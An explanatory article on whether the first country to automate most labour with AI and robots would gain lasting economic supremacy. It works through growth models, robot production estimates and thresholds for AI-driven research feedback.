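# Whether the first country to automate most labour would gain lasting economic supremacy

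## The scenario and the economics needed to follow it

Economists and AI researchers disagree about what the first country to automate nearly all work with AI and robots would gain. One view is that it would gain lasting economic supremacy, meaning that its output would grow so much faster than everyone else's that all other countries combined would become economically minor, and none would later catch up. This view rests on a chain of four claims.

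1. AI and robots automate most labour, physical as well as cognitive.
2. Growth then becomes explosive, meaning that output grows about ten times faster than the 2 to 3 percent a year usual in rich countries, and keeps doing so.
3. The country that automates first (the leader) pulls ahead of those that automate later (the followers).
4. The lead lasts.

Each claim can fail while the ones before it hold. AI might master office work while robots still cannot rewire a house. Machines might do every task, but growth could stay modest because something they cannot make, such as land, is scarce. Explosive growth might begin in many countries at nearly the same time, because followers copy the leader's machines, so that no country gains much on the others. Or the leader might pull far ahead for a generation or two and then lose its lead, as Britain did after industrialising first. The conclusion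 could also come true without explosive growth, because a country that grew only slightly faster than the rest for a century or more would end up dominant.

Opinion divides into roughly four camps. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, tentatively argues in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that a leader could produce more than 99 percent of world output if it worked hard to keep its technology from spreading. A second camp expects the leader to gain a larger share, but well short of the whole. A third thinks followers will catch up, because copying a technique costs less than inventing it. Most economists, as Forethought concedes, expect no great acceleration in growth, or at least none soon; a recent example is Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026).

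### Output, shares and growth rates

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces for final use in a year. If a baker buys $1 of flour and sells the bread for $3, GDP rises by $3, not $4, because the price of the bread already includes the flour.

The two countries most likely to lead in AI are also the two largest economies. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), using October forecasts from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), puts American GDP in 2026 at $32.64 trillion and China's at $21.55 trillion, out of a world total of just over $128 trillion. That gives the United States about 25 percent of world output and China about 17 percent.

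Those figures convert yuan into dollars at market exchange rates. But a haircut costs less in China than in America, so economists often value the same goods at the same prices everywhere, a method called purchasing power parity. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) uses this method and reverses the order, giving China 19.6 percent of world output in 2025 and the United States 14.6 percent. Market rates are a better guide to what a country can buy abroad, such as imported chips, while purchasing power parity better reflects how much it produces. No country comes near half of world output on either measure, let alone the 90 or 99 percent that "outgrowing the world" would require.

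Kurtenbach (2026), in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, reports that the IMF expects the American economy to grow by 2.3 percent in both 2026 and 2027. The IMF's April tables project 4.4 percent growth for China in 2026. Growth rates are easier to grasp as doubling times. At low rates, dividing 70 by the percentage gives the doubling time in years, so an economy growing at 2 percent a year doubles in 35 years. This shortcut becomes inaccurate at high rates, so the table uses the exact formula, ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*), where *g* is the growth rate.

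| Growth per year | Doubling time | Output after 35 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 2 |
| 2.3% (United States, 2026 forecast) | 30 years | 2.2 |
| 4.4% (China, 2026 forecast) | 16 years | 4.5 |
| 30% (explosive) | 2.6 years | about 9,700 |
| 100% | 1 year | about 34 billion |

The last row is there for scale. Output that doubled every year would run into some physical limit long before 35 years had passed.

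Every row describes exponential growth, in which the rate is constant and each doubling takes as long as the one before. In superexponential growth, the rate keeps rising. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of the growth models, gives the example of robots that double their numbers in one year and triple them in the next. A stock of 100 robots that doubles every year goes to 200, 400 and 800. If it doubles, triples and then quadruples, it goes to 200, 600 and 2,400. Some economists call this accelerating pattern "explosive", but a steady 30 percent a year is also explosive, even though it is only exponential. Superexponential growth can also be slow, as when the rate rises from 2 to 3 percent over a century.

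### What output is made from

A production function is a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. A common textbook version has capital *K* (machines, buildings, software), labour *L* and technology *A*:

*Y* = *A* × *K*^(1/3) × *L*^(2/3)

Doubling both the machines and the workers doubles output *Y*. Doubling the machines alone raises output by only 26 percent, since the cube root of 2 is 1.26. Each further machine adds less than the last because the same workers have to run them all. Doubling *A* doubles output from the same machines and workers.

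Economists call *A* total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. They cannot observe it directly, so they compute its growth as the part of output growth that increases in labour and capital don't explain. If output and the stock of machines both grow by 3 percent in a year, hours worked do not change, and machines have a weight of one third, then machines account for 1 percentage point of the growth in output. The other 2 points are growth in total factor productivity. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) studied the sources of this growth in key sectors of the American economy. Their preliminary figures attribute most of it to improvements in machines. On individual tasks, the productivity of capital has risen at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour. Automating a task therefore moves it from labour, which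 improves slowly, to machines, which improve quickly.

If firms pay for each unit of an input what one more unit would add to output, the exponents in the formula also equal each input's share of income. The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, is about 60 percent in the United States. Economists often round this up to two thirds in their models, so Trammell and Korinek put capital's share at 33 percent.

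How far machines can raise output without more people depends on whether the two are substitutes or complements. An excavator is a substitute for fifty people with shovels but a complement to its driver, because a second excavator moves no more earth without a second driver. For the economy as a whole, economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms raise the amount of machinery per worker when machinery becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to labour. If machinery becomes 10 percent cheaper and firms use 5 percent more of it per worker, the elasticity is 0.5, and capital's share of income falls because the price dropped by more than the quantity rose. If they use 15 percent more, the elasticity is 1.5 and capital's share rises. Economists call capital and labour "gross complements" when the elasticity is below one and "gross substitutes" when it is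 above one. The textbook formula has an elasticity of exactly one, which is why its income shares never change.

Trammell and Korinek take today's elasticity of substitution between capital and labour to be one or less. In the scenario, AI and robots must raise it above one, so that machines can keep adding output when the number of workers doesn't grow.

### Why growth has been steady for a century and a half

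Income per person in the United States has grown at about 2 percent a year for 150 years. The Stanford economist Charles Jones emphasises this record in *AI and Economic Growth* (Jones 2025), a talk at the San Francisco Federal Reserve. Growth stayed close to that rate as Americans adopted electricity, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet. It did so even though a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, a comparison Jones makes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026). Labour's share of income has also been roughly constant. Economists call these two regularities the Kaldor facts, after Nicholas Kaldor, who identified them in 1957.

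The standard explanation is that higher output now leads to more machines but not more labour, the other main input. A country invests part of its output in machines, which produce more output, and part of that buys more machines. Labour used to grow in a similar way. In farming societies, better harvests kept more children alive, and they grew up to work the fields. In rich countries today, higher income no longer leads to more people, so machines accumulate while the labour force grows slowly or not at all.

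A worked example shows how quickly this stops growth. Take a country with a fixed number of workers, fixed technology, machines worth 300 and output of 100 a year. It saves a fifth of its output, so it builds 20 of new machinery a year, while 5 percent of the old stock, or 15, wears out, leaving a net increase of 5. As the stock grows, wear rises in proportion to it, but output, by the formula above, rises more slowly. Growth ends when the stock reaches about 462 and output about 115, because the country then builds 23 a year and 23 wears out. Saving has produced a one-off 15 percent rise in output.

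After that, only better technology keeps output rising. On a steady path, the stock of machines grows at the same rate as output, *g*, and accounts for a third of output growth. With labour constant, *g* therefore equals growth in total factor productivity plus *g*/3, so *g* is one and a half times productivity growth. Output growth of 2 percent a year needs productivity growth of about 1.3 percent.

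The next question is why technology has improved so steadily, and in the 2025 talk Jones again points to people. Any number of workers can use an idea at once, so living standards depend on the total stock of ideas, and ideas come from people looking for them. New ideas also get harder to find, so sustained growth in income per person needs a growing number of people searching, which in the long run means a growing population. Jones (2023), in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, adds that rising education and rising investment in research have both lifted American growth since the 1950s, and that neither can rise forever. Human labour therefore limits growth through both production and research.

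The 150-year record is good evidence that a spectacular invention need not raise the growth rate, but it is much weaker evidence about full automation, because every invention in it left people doing a large part of the work. Jones thinks AI may be just the next big idea needed to keep growth at 2 percent, or this time may be different. He leans towards profound change over 25 years, though not necessarily over five. In a 2026 essay, Jones expects any acceleration to be delayed by weak links, which are tasks that stay slow or costly while others become cheap. Growth can accelerate, though. Trammell and Korinek note that world growth sped up once before, with the Industrial Revolution.

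### When a lead grows and when it stays the same

None of this yet favours one country over another. If all countries grow at the same constant rate, their shares of world output stay the same. American output is about 1.5 times China's at market exchange rates. If both grow at 3 percent a year for *t* years, the ratio is (32.64 × 1.03^*t*) / (21.55 × 1.03^*t*), and the growth terms cancel. After 23 years both economies have roughly doubled and the gap between them has grown from $11 trillion to $22 trillion, but the ratio is still 1.5. If every country grew at 30 percent a year instead, all of them would become far richer, but none would gain on the others.

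Countries' shares of world output change when their growth rates differ, by an amount that depends on the size of the difference and how long it lasts. China is currently growing faster than the United States. If both countries kept growing at the rates the IMF projected in April for 2026, and exchange rates stayed the same, China's economy would match the United States' in size in about 20 years. However, the IMF also projects that growth will slow by 2031, to 3.3 percent in China and 1.8 percent in the United States.

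If a leader starts with 25 percent of world output and grows at 30 percent a year while all other countries grow at 3 percent, its share passes 90 percent in about 14 years and 99 percent in about 24. If the other countries also reach 30 percent growth after five years, the leader's share levels off at about 52 percent. If the leader instead grows at 5 percent a year and the others at 2 percent, it needs about 114 years to reach 90 percent. How long followers take to match the leader's growth rate can therefore matter as much as the rate itself.

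Under superexponential growth, a larger economy may grow faster simply because it is larger. Forethought bases its main argument on this possibility.

### Economic and military routes to dominance

A very large share of world output is not the same as power over other countries. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme form of such power a "decisive strategic advantage". An actor has it when its technological and other advantages are, in the words Forethought quotes, "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The definition concerns what the actor could do, so a country might have a decisive strategic advantage and never use it.

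The obvious route to supremacy is military. A state might, for example, develop a weapon that disarms its rivals, and a brief, narrow lead in one technology might be enough. The economic route needs a broad lead that lasts for years, but Forethought points out that a country could follow it without acting aggressively or breaking any international norm. Its rivals need not even become poorer, since a follower that doubles its output while the leader multiplies its own a thousandfold is better off than before, though far weaker relative to the leader. Once the leader produces 99 percent of world output, it can match the rest of the world's production with about 1 percent of its own, and could easily outspend all other armies combined.

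The slowness of this route is also its weakness, because rivals can see the leader's factories multiplying while they are still able to resist. Forethought sets aside the possibility that they would intervene by force and considers only the economic fundamentals.

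## The case for explosive growth when machines build machines

If AI and robots could do people's jobs, a country could build workers as well as machines. That change alone could make growth explosive, even if nobody invented anything further. (AI might also speed up invention, which is a separate argument.)

### Growth without a shortage of workers

The country in the earlier example stopped growing because its number of workers was fixed. Now let machines do the workers' jobs as well. If the country doubles its machines, robots included, it doubles everything that goes into production, so output doubles too:

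*Y* = *A* × *K*

Here *A* is the output that one unit of capital produces in a year. Trammell and Korinek interpret it as the number of machines a machine can build per year. The country invests a share *s* of its output, and a share *δ* of its capital wears out each year, so capital grows by *sAK* − *δK*. Dividing by *K* gives the growth rate of capital, and therefore of output:

*g* = *sA* − *δ*

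Growth no longer fades as machines accumulate. These cases show how its speed depends on the numbers used, with 5 percent of capital wearing out each year in every case.

| Share of output saved | Output per unit of capital | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1/3 | 3.3% | 21 years |
| 50% | 1/3 | 11.7% | 6.3 years |
| 25% | 1 | 20% | 3.8 years |
| 50% | 1 | 45% | 1.9 years |

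The country in the top row has automated everything and still grows at only about 3 percent a year, hardly faster than rich countries do now. The country in the bottom row grows explosively, partly because it saves twice as much but mostly because its capital produces output worth its own cost in one year instead of three. Growth therefore depends on how quickly a machine worker, together with everything it needs to do its job, repays its cost. Growing at 30 percent a year requires capital that pays for itself within about 17 months if the country saves half its output, or in less than nine months if it saves a quarter.

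A robot on its own could repay its cost much faster than that. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) considers a robot that costs $30,000 and works around the clock, replacing labour that costs $30 an hour. It does about $263,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost.) But the robot also needs a factory, steel and electricity, and those take much longer to repay.

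Trammell and Korinek find that rapid growth follows whenever machines are gross substitutes for labour, even imperfect ones. If robots also become cheaper or more productive, *A* rises and growth becomes superexponential. If *A* starts at 1 and rises by 2 percent a year in a country that saves half its output, annual growth increases from 45 percent to 56 percent after ten years and 69 percent after twenty. People might save less as they grew richer, but under standard assumptions the high return on saving would keep them from cutting back enough to stop the acceleration.

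If it is possible at any price to build machines that can do all work, rising wages will eventually make those machines worth buying, even if robots do not become cheap first. Trammell and Korinek therefore expect rapid growth at some point, whether or not it is close. They find no sign of it in current data, including data on the supply chains for robots and computers.

In an intermediate case, machines build other machines without human help, but consumer goods still need people. If machines have a weight of one third in making consumer goods, consumption grows only about a third as fast as the stock of machines. A country in this position could build up enormous industrial capacity while its people's living standards rose much more slowly.

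### Land and raw materials

Robots can build factories, but they cannot build land. Trammell and Korinek put the share of income that goes to natural resources at under 5 percent and see no clear rise in it. With a 5 percent share for land *W*, and machines in place of workers, the production function becomes:

*Y* = *A* × *K*^0.95 × *W*^0.05

Doubling the machines on the same land now raises output by 93 percent instead of 100, so growth slows gradually as machines accumulate. If growth starts at 45 percent, as in the bottom row of the table, it falls to about 30 percent by the time the country has a thousand times as many machines.

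Better technology would still be the only source of long-run growth, but it would have a much larger effect than it does today. Because machines accumulate in step with output, long-run growth equals productivity growth divided by the share of income that goes to inputs the country cannot accumulate. Today that input is labour, which earns two thirds of income, so output grows one and a half times as fast as productivity. If machines replaced labour, the input would be land, with a 5 percent share, and output would grow 20 times as fast as productivity. Productivity growth of 1.3 percent a year would then yield output growth of about 26 percent.

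This calculation assumes that land's share stays at 5 percent, which requires firms to work around scarcity, such as with taller buildings or thinner wires. If they cannot, the owners of scarce resources take a growing share of income and growth eventually slows. Trammell and Korinek note that estimates of how easily firms can substitute for energy are often low in the short run and much higher in the long run. An economy that doubled every year or two would have little time to adjust, so the short-run estimates may be the relevant ones.

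Land and energy still leave a lot of room for growth. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) points out that cities and other built-up areas cover only about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and puts world energy use at roughly a thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the planet. It concludes that output could grow about a hundredfold even without more efficient use of land or energy. At 30 percent a year, that would take about 18 years. Land and energy therefore limit how long explosive growth could last more than whether it could begin.

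### Computing power and digital workers

Machine workers also need computing power, which Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, treats as the main limit on growth. Restrepo, an economist at Yale, distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, while literature and hospitality may be supplementary. Once AI can do every task for some finite amount of computing, firms eventually automate all the bottleneck work, though they may leave some supplementary work to people. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output becomes a sum:

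*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *H*)

*Q* is the economy's computing power, including the energy that physical work requires. *H* is human labour, measured by the computing needed to replace it. Since *H* stays roughly constant while *Q* keeps growing, output eventually grows at the same rate as computing power. Restrepo concludes that growth need not explode, because that would require an explosion in computing power.

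Restrepo uses "explosion" to mean superexponential growth, but exponential growth at the pace of computing could still be extremely fast. According to Restrepo's figures, the world's computing capacity rose a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, or about 29 percent a year. Output growing at that rate would double in under three years.

In Restrepo's model, computing grows at a rate that does not depend on the size of the economy, whereas in the *AK* model a larger economy builds more machines, including chips. Restrepo's assumption may fit the first few years, when chip plants are scarce and slow to build. It is harder to defend later, since a country with ten times as many factories could presumably make more chips. However, computing grew at 29 percent a year while it was a small part of the economy and could draw workers and materials from the rest. If it became most of the economy, it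 could grow only as fast as the mines, power stations and factories that supply it.

Erdil and Besiroglu model an economy in which firms invest in both ordinary capital and AI workers, with no improvement in technology. They find that growth exceeds 30 percent a year if an AI worker costs less than $150,000 × *s*^(10/7), where *s* is the saving rate. Using 2023 chip prices and one estimate of the computing done by a human brain (10^15 operations per second), they arrive at about $15,000 per worker, excluding the cost of a robot body. At that cost, a saving rate of 20 percent is enough, which is ordinary for a rich country. If matching a brain takes ten times as much computing, the cost rises to $150,000, and even a saving rate of 100 percent would barely be enough. Chip prices were then halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate the cost would fall tenfold in roughly eight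 years.

This fast-growing digital workforce is one of Erdil and Besiroglu's three reasons to expect explosive growth. The second is that they expect AI workers to speed up research. The third is that automation could cause a one-off jump in output large enough to make growth explosive while it lasted. Suppose machines do 90 percent of tasks at almost no cost and people do the rest. Everyone can then work on the remaining tenth of tasks, which get ten times as much labour. If *f* is the share of tasks left to people and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, output rises by a factor of (1/*f*)^(1/(1−*σ*)). Output rises a hundredfold if *f* is 10 percent and *σ* is 0.5, and eightfold if *f* is 25 percent and *σ* is one third. An eightfold rise within eight years would be explosive, but over 40 years it would mean growth of only about 5 percent a year.

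Erdil and Besiroglu then consider nine objections and judge how likely each is to prevent explosive growth.

| Objection | Likely to prevent it? | Main reply |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | Unlikely | Countries would have to hold back together for decades, despite huge gains from defecting |
| Land, energy or capital runs short | Unlikely | There is room for about a hundredfold growth |
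| Automation proceeds slowly | Unlikely | The last tasks to be automated add the most output, so growth bunches at the end |
| AI is too unreliable to work unsupervised | Unlikely | People would have to keep a large share of tasks that are hard to substitute for |
| Official statistics miss the growth | Unlikely | Past errors have been small |
| Research becomes too hard | Very unlikely | More AI workers raise output even without new ideas |
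| Customers prefer human service | Very unlikely | Output could still rise at least eightfold |
| Electricity and computers did not speed up growth | Very unlikely | Neither could replace labour in general |
| The laws of physics set a ceiling | Very unlikely | The ceiling is far away |

These verdicts are judgements, and several small risks can add up to a large one. Erdil and Besiroglu think the risks overlap, because a single cause, such as tasks being hard to substitute for one another, would strengthen several objections. They conclude that if AI can do most or all tasks, explosive growth by the end of this century is "about as likely as not", which is a much weaker claim than that explosive growth would soon follow automation.

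### How fast could factories copy themselves?

The growth models treat all capital as interchangeable, with no distinction between a bulldozer and a chip plant. Estimates based on real factories suggest that an "industrial explosion" could come in three stages.

In the opening stage, robots are still clumsy but AI is good enough to direct human workers. In some mostly manual jobs, a worker three standard deviations above the mean (about one in 700) produces 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the average worker. Studies of firms suggest that a company two standard deviations above the mean is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average one. If AI brought everyone up to those levels, better work might double output and better management might triple it, for a sixfold gain. Moving more people into physical work could bring the total to about tenfold. This estimate looks generous, because productive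 firms often have better equipment as well as better managers, and AI advice would not upgrade the equipment at other firms.

Robots then take over the physical work and build more robots and factories. American manufacturers produce about 48 cents of value a year for each dollar of buildings and equipment they own, according to figures from the Bureau of Economic Analysis. If all of that output were new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less. An estimate based on the payback time of a humanoid robot, allowing for the other capital needed to build it, also comes to about a year.

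Binder reaches a similar figure with a more detailed calculation. Input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s, record what every industry buys from every other. Binder combines the American tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries, with data on the equipment each industry uses. Binder then uses a method developed by the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate the fastest rate at which the whole system could expand.

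Suppose a machine can build a copy of itself in one year, every ten machines need one power station, and 20 machines take a year to build a power station. A country has 100 machines and ten power stations. If 33 machines build machines and 67 build power stations, the country ends the year with about a third more of each. At that rate the economy takes nearly two and a half years to double, because two thirds of the work goes into power stations. So even if robots pay for themselves in six weeks, the economy will not necessarily double in six weeks.

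Binder's results assume that robots and AI do all the work and that production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017.

| Assumption | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| All output reinvested | About 1 year |
| Half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| No fossil fuels | Closer to 2 years than 1 |
| Electricity supply, starting from today's economy | About 4 years, then 2 more |

The last row matters most for the early years. The American economy produces mostly consumer goods and services, whereas one built for rapid growth would consist mainly of mines, metalworks, machine shops and construction firms. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder's technical series, models the change from the first to the second. Machinery output doubles within months, because it starts small and other industries can supply it. Electricity output grows slowest, because the industry is already large and power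 stations need a lot of capital. With half of output saved and a half-year delay before new capital starts working, electricity takes 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 to double again. Even these figures assume that factories run day and night.

Binder says that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not slow growth much. But at today's factory hours, the figures in *The AI Industrial Explosion* show that such a rise would lengthen the doubling time from about 15 months to just over two years. The calculation measures physical output rather than GDP. If robots make goods almost free, the quantity of goods can double while their total value rises much less.

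The final stage is the most speculative. As robot-makers gain experience, robots become cheaper to build and so multiply faster. Learning curves in related industries suggest that the number of robots would have to double between one and five times for their growth rate to double. After enough improvement, very small machines might double in days or weeks. The evidence comes from biology: under good conditions, fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Fast replication is therefore physically possible, but these animals only make more of themselves, from food that other organisms have already produced, whereas an industrial system also has to make turbines and computer chips.

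### What could slow the doublings

Robot production is growing much more slowly than the industrial estimates would suggest. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate recent trends for five types of robot.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of annual production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
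| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

The average is about three years. Humanoids are growing fastest, but from a tiny base, and most buyers want them for research or publicity. This doesn't directly contradict Binder, because Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories and mostly set aside robots building robots. Their study is a better guide to how long it would take before robots could build robots in large numbers.

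They look at cases where governments suddenly needed far more of a product. When the United States mobilised for the Second World War, annual growth in its fighter production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold. Across the most comparable cases, the yearly growth multiple rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. A similar surge in demand for robots would cut the doubling time for robotic arms, drones and wheeled robots to between 10 and 16 months, close to Binder's figure. But even in wartime, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

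The tightest limit on humanoid robot production is the supply of precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint. If robot-makers bought the world's entire output, they could build about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times the 2025 figure. Reducers are much easier to make than chips, and Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise output 10 to 30 times. If the surge came at the end of 2027, they think robot-makers could plausibly be building 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Ten million robots working without a break would work as many hours as about 44 million people, roughly a quarter of the American labour force, which would still be far from full automation.

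Denain and Rivière estimate that a new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, although a Western firm could convert an existing car plant in six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas.

Such delays set a minimum replication time, however cheap the robots are. If an economy doubles every ten months, materials tied up for two years in an unfinished factory could otherwise have more than doubled twice. Binder accounts for this lost growth. With delays of about six months for buildings and five weeks for equipment, the fully converted economy still doubles in roughly 13 months, and a more detailed calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives about a year. Longer delays matter more during the changeover. If new capital takes a year to start working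 and the country saves 30 percent of its output, electricity supply takes nearly seven years to double for the first time.

Energy is the more serious physical constraint. Binder estimates that building enough capital for an economy four times today's size would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much of it would be disastrous for the climate. Solar power, batteries and nuclear plants could replace both, but growth would be slower. Binder's original solar estimate assumed four hours of battery storage, which Binder agreed is not enough in reply to a reader.

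Another reader suggested that advanced chip plants, which are complex and slow to build, could delay the whole expansion. Binder doubts this because chips make up a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, but concedes that one of the broader industries in the tables could contain a hidden bottleneck, since an industry average would not reveal a shortage of one specialised machine.

Finally, explosive growth requires demand for the output. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or between three and four doublings. After that, growth would continue only if people kept finding new things to want, or if countries kept building because they feared falling behind.

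## The case for explosive growth when machines do the research

Invention offers a second route to explosive growth. In the capital-only model, machines can multiply without any improvement in technology. When AI does the research, technological progress speeds up, because better AI does better research, which produces better AI. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British mathematician I. J. Good, describes this loop, starting with a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would "unquestionably" follow.

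Explosive growth doesn't necessarily follow when machines do the research, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. If the first improvement makes a machine twice as good at research, but the second takes ten times as much work to find as the first, progress slows down.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones brought automated research into growth theory in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They let machines take over research tasks as well as production tasks, and showed that under some assumptions growth would accelerate until output became infinite at a finite date. Economists call this a singularity. No real economy can produce infinite output, so in practice growth would accelerate only until something outside the model, such as a shortage of land or energy, stopped it.

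### The feedback equation

Let *S* be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling *S* lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers of the same quality. Let *R* be the amount of research effort. With suitable units, a simple equation for progress is:

growth rate of *S* = *R* × *S*^(−*β*)

The exponent *β* measures diminishing returns to research. If *β* is 1, each doubling of *S* doubles the effort needed to keep software improving at the same percentage rate. If *β* is 2, each doubling of *S* quadruples it. With a fixed number of human researchers, any *β* above zero makes the growth rate fall toward zero.

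Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling *S* also doubles the number of researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *S*:

growth rate of *S* = *S* × *S*^(−*β*) = *S*^(1−*β*)

Everything depends on whether *β* is above or below 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| *β* | Growth | Length of the first five doublings, in months |
|---|---|---|
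| 0.5 | Superexponential | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 |
| 1 | Exponential | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 1.5 | Slowing | 12, 17, 24, 34, 48 |

In the top row, infinitely many doublings fit into about three and a half years. But the date of a singularity also depends on the initial growth rate. With a *β* of 0.95 and initial growth of 3 percent a year, it would take nearly 670 years. A *β* below 1 therefore implies that growth would accelerate, but the acceleration could be too slow for anyone alive today to notice.

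Economists estimate *β* from history by dividing the growth rate of research effort by the growth rate of the technology it produced. In the best-known case, computer chips, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of transistors took 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The number of transistors on a chip rose about a millionfold over the same period, so *β* for chips is only about 0.2 (a million to the power 0.2 is about 16), and returns diminished much less steeply than the 18-fold increase alone suggests. For the economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues estimated *β* at about 3.1, which means research effort had to grow about three times as fast as productivity.

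### Feedback between kinds of research

One technology improving itself is a special case. Better AI software can help design chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers, who then improve software further. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model these spillovers between software (*S*), chips (*H*) and general technology (*A*). They add a second loop that runs through the economy: better technology raises output, and higher output pays for more research. They use "explosive" to mean superexponential, and find that growth becomes explosive when:

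f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α)β_A) > 1

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| f_Y | Share of the work of producing goods and services that AI does | Varies |
| f_S, f_H, f_A | Share of the work of software, chip and general research that AI does | Varies |
| β_S | Diminishing returns in software research | About 1 |
| β_H | Diminishing returns in chip research | 0.2 |
| β_A | Diminishing returns in general research | 3.1 |
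| 1−α | Labour share of income (α is capital's share) | About 0.6 |

To see where the terms come from, suppose the economy gets 1 percent more AI labour. AI labour here means the number of chips times their quality times the efficiency of the software running on them.

- In ordinary production, output eventually rises by f_Y percent, which pays for f_Y percent more chips.
- In software research, effort rises by f_S percent. Diminishing returns eventually use up the extra effort, but by then software is f_S/β_S percent better.
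- In chip research, by the same reasoning, chips become f_H/β_H percent better.
- In general research, technology becomes f_A/β_A percent better. Output rises by more than that, because a richer economy also builds more machines. Dividing by the labour share accounts for the extra machines, and the higher output again pays for more chips.

More chips, better chips and better software all add to AI labour, so the sum of the four terms is the percentage by which AI labour rises after one round of the loop. If an initial 1 percent increase produces a further 0.8 percent, the next round adds 0.64 percent and the increases shrink towards zero. If it produces a further 1.3 percent, each increase is larger than the last.

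With these values, the four shares have weights of 1, 1, 5 and 0.54. If AI does the same share *f* of the work in every sector, the weighted sum is 7.54 × *f*, which exceeds 1 once *f* passes 13 percent.

| Where AI does the work | Combined weight | Share needed for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 7.54 | 13% |
| Software and chip research | 6 | 17% |
| Chip research only | 5 | 20% |
| Software research only | 1 | Full automation only reaches the borderline |
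| Ordinary production only | 1 | Full automation only reaches the borderline |
| General research only | 0.54 | Full automation isn't enough |

Automating all ordinary production and nothing else gives a sum of exactly 1 and steady exponential growth, which is the capital-only model again. Automating a small amount of research as well makes the growth rate rise over time.

### How much weight the thresholds can bear

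Davidson and colleagues also simulate a case in which AI does all software research but only 5 percent of the work in every other sector. The sum is then about 1.33. Calibrated to trends in AI progress, their simulation reaches a singularity within six years.

Output would lag well behind technology, though. When AI does 5 percent of the work of production, a thousandfold rise in AI labour raises output by only about 40 percent, since 1,000 to the power 0.05 is 1.41. Software could improve enormously before GDP showed much change. (A scenario model from the Anthropic Institute finds only small research effects by 2030.)

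Whether a fully automated software industry would accelerate on its own depends on β_S, whose value is highly uncertain. At 0.8 the industry would accelerate, and at 1.2 it would slow down. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that the evidence suggests feedback could overcome diminishing returns, which would mean β_S is below 1.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as research effort. Suppose software efficiency triples every year while an AI company's research staff grows by half and the computing power it uses for experiments quadruples. Measuring effort by staff gives a β_S of about 0.37, which implies an explosion, while measuring it by computing power gives about 1.26, which implies a slowdown. AI companies' experience doesn't settle which measure is right. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026),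 Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, attributes most of the recent growth in AI capabilities to better algorithms, yet calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

In the six-year scenario, with 5 percent automation elsewhere, growth still accelerates at higher values of β_S, as long as they are below about 1.5, but the singularity would come later.

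The low thresholds in the table depend much more on the value for chips, β_H, than on the value for software, β_S. If β_S were 2 instead of 1, the threshold for automation everywhere would rise only from 13 to 14 percent. If β_H were 1 instead of 0.2, that threshold would rise to 28 percent, and the threshold for software and chip research together would rise from 17 to 50 percent.

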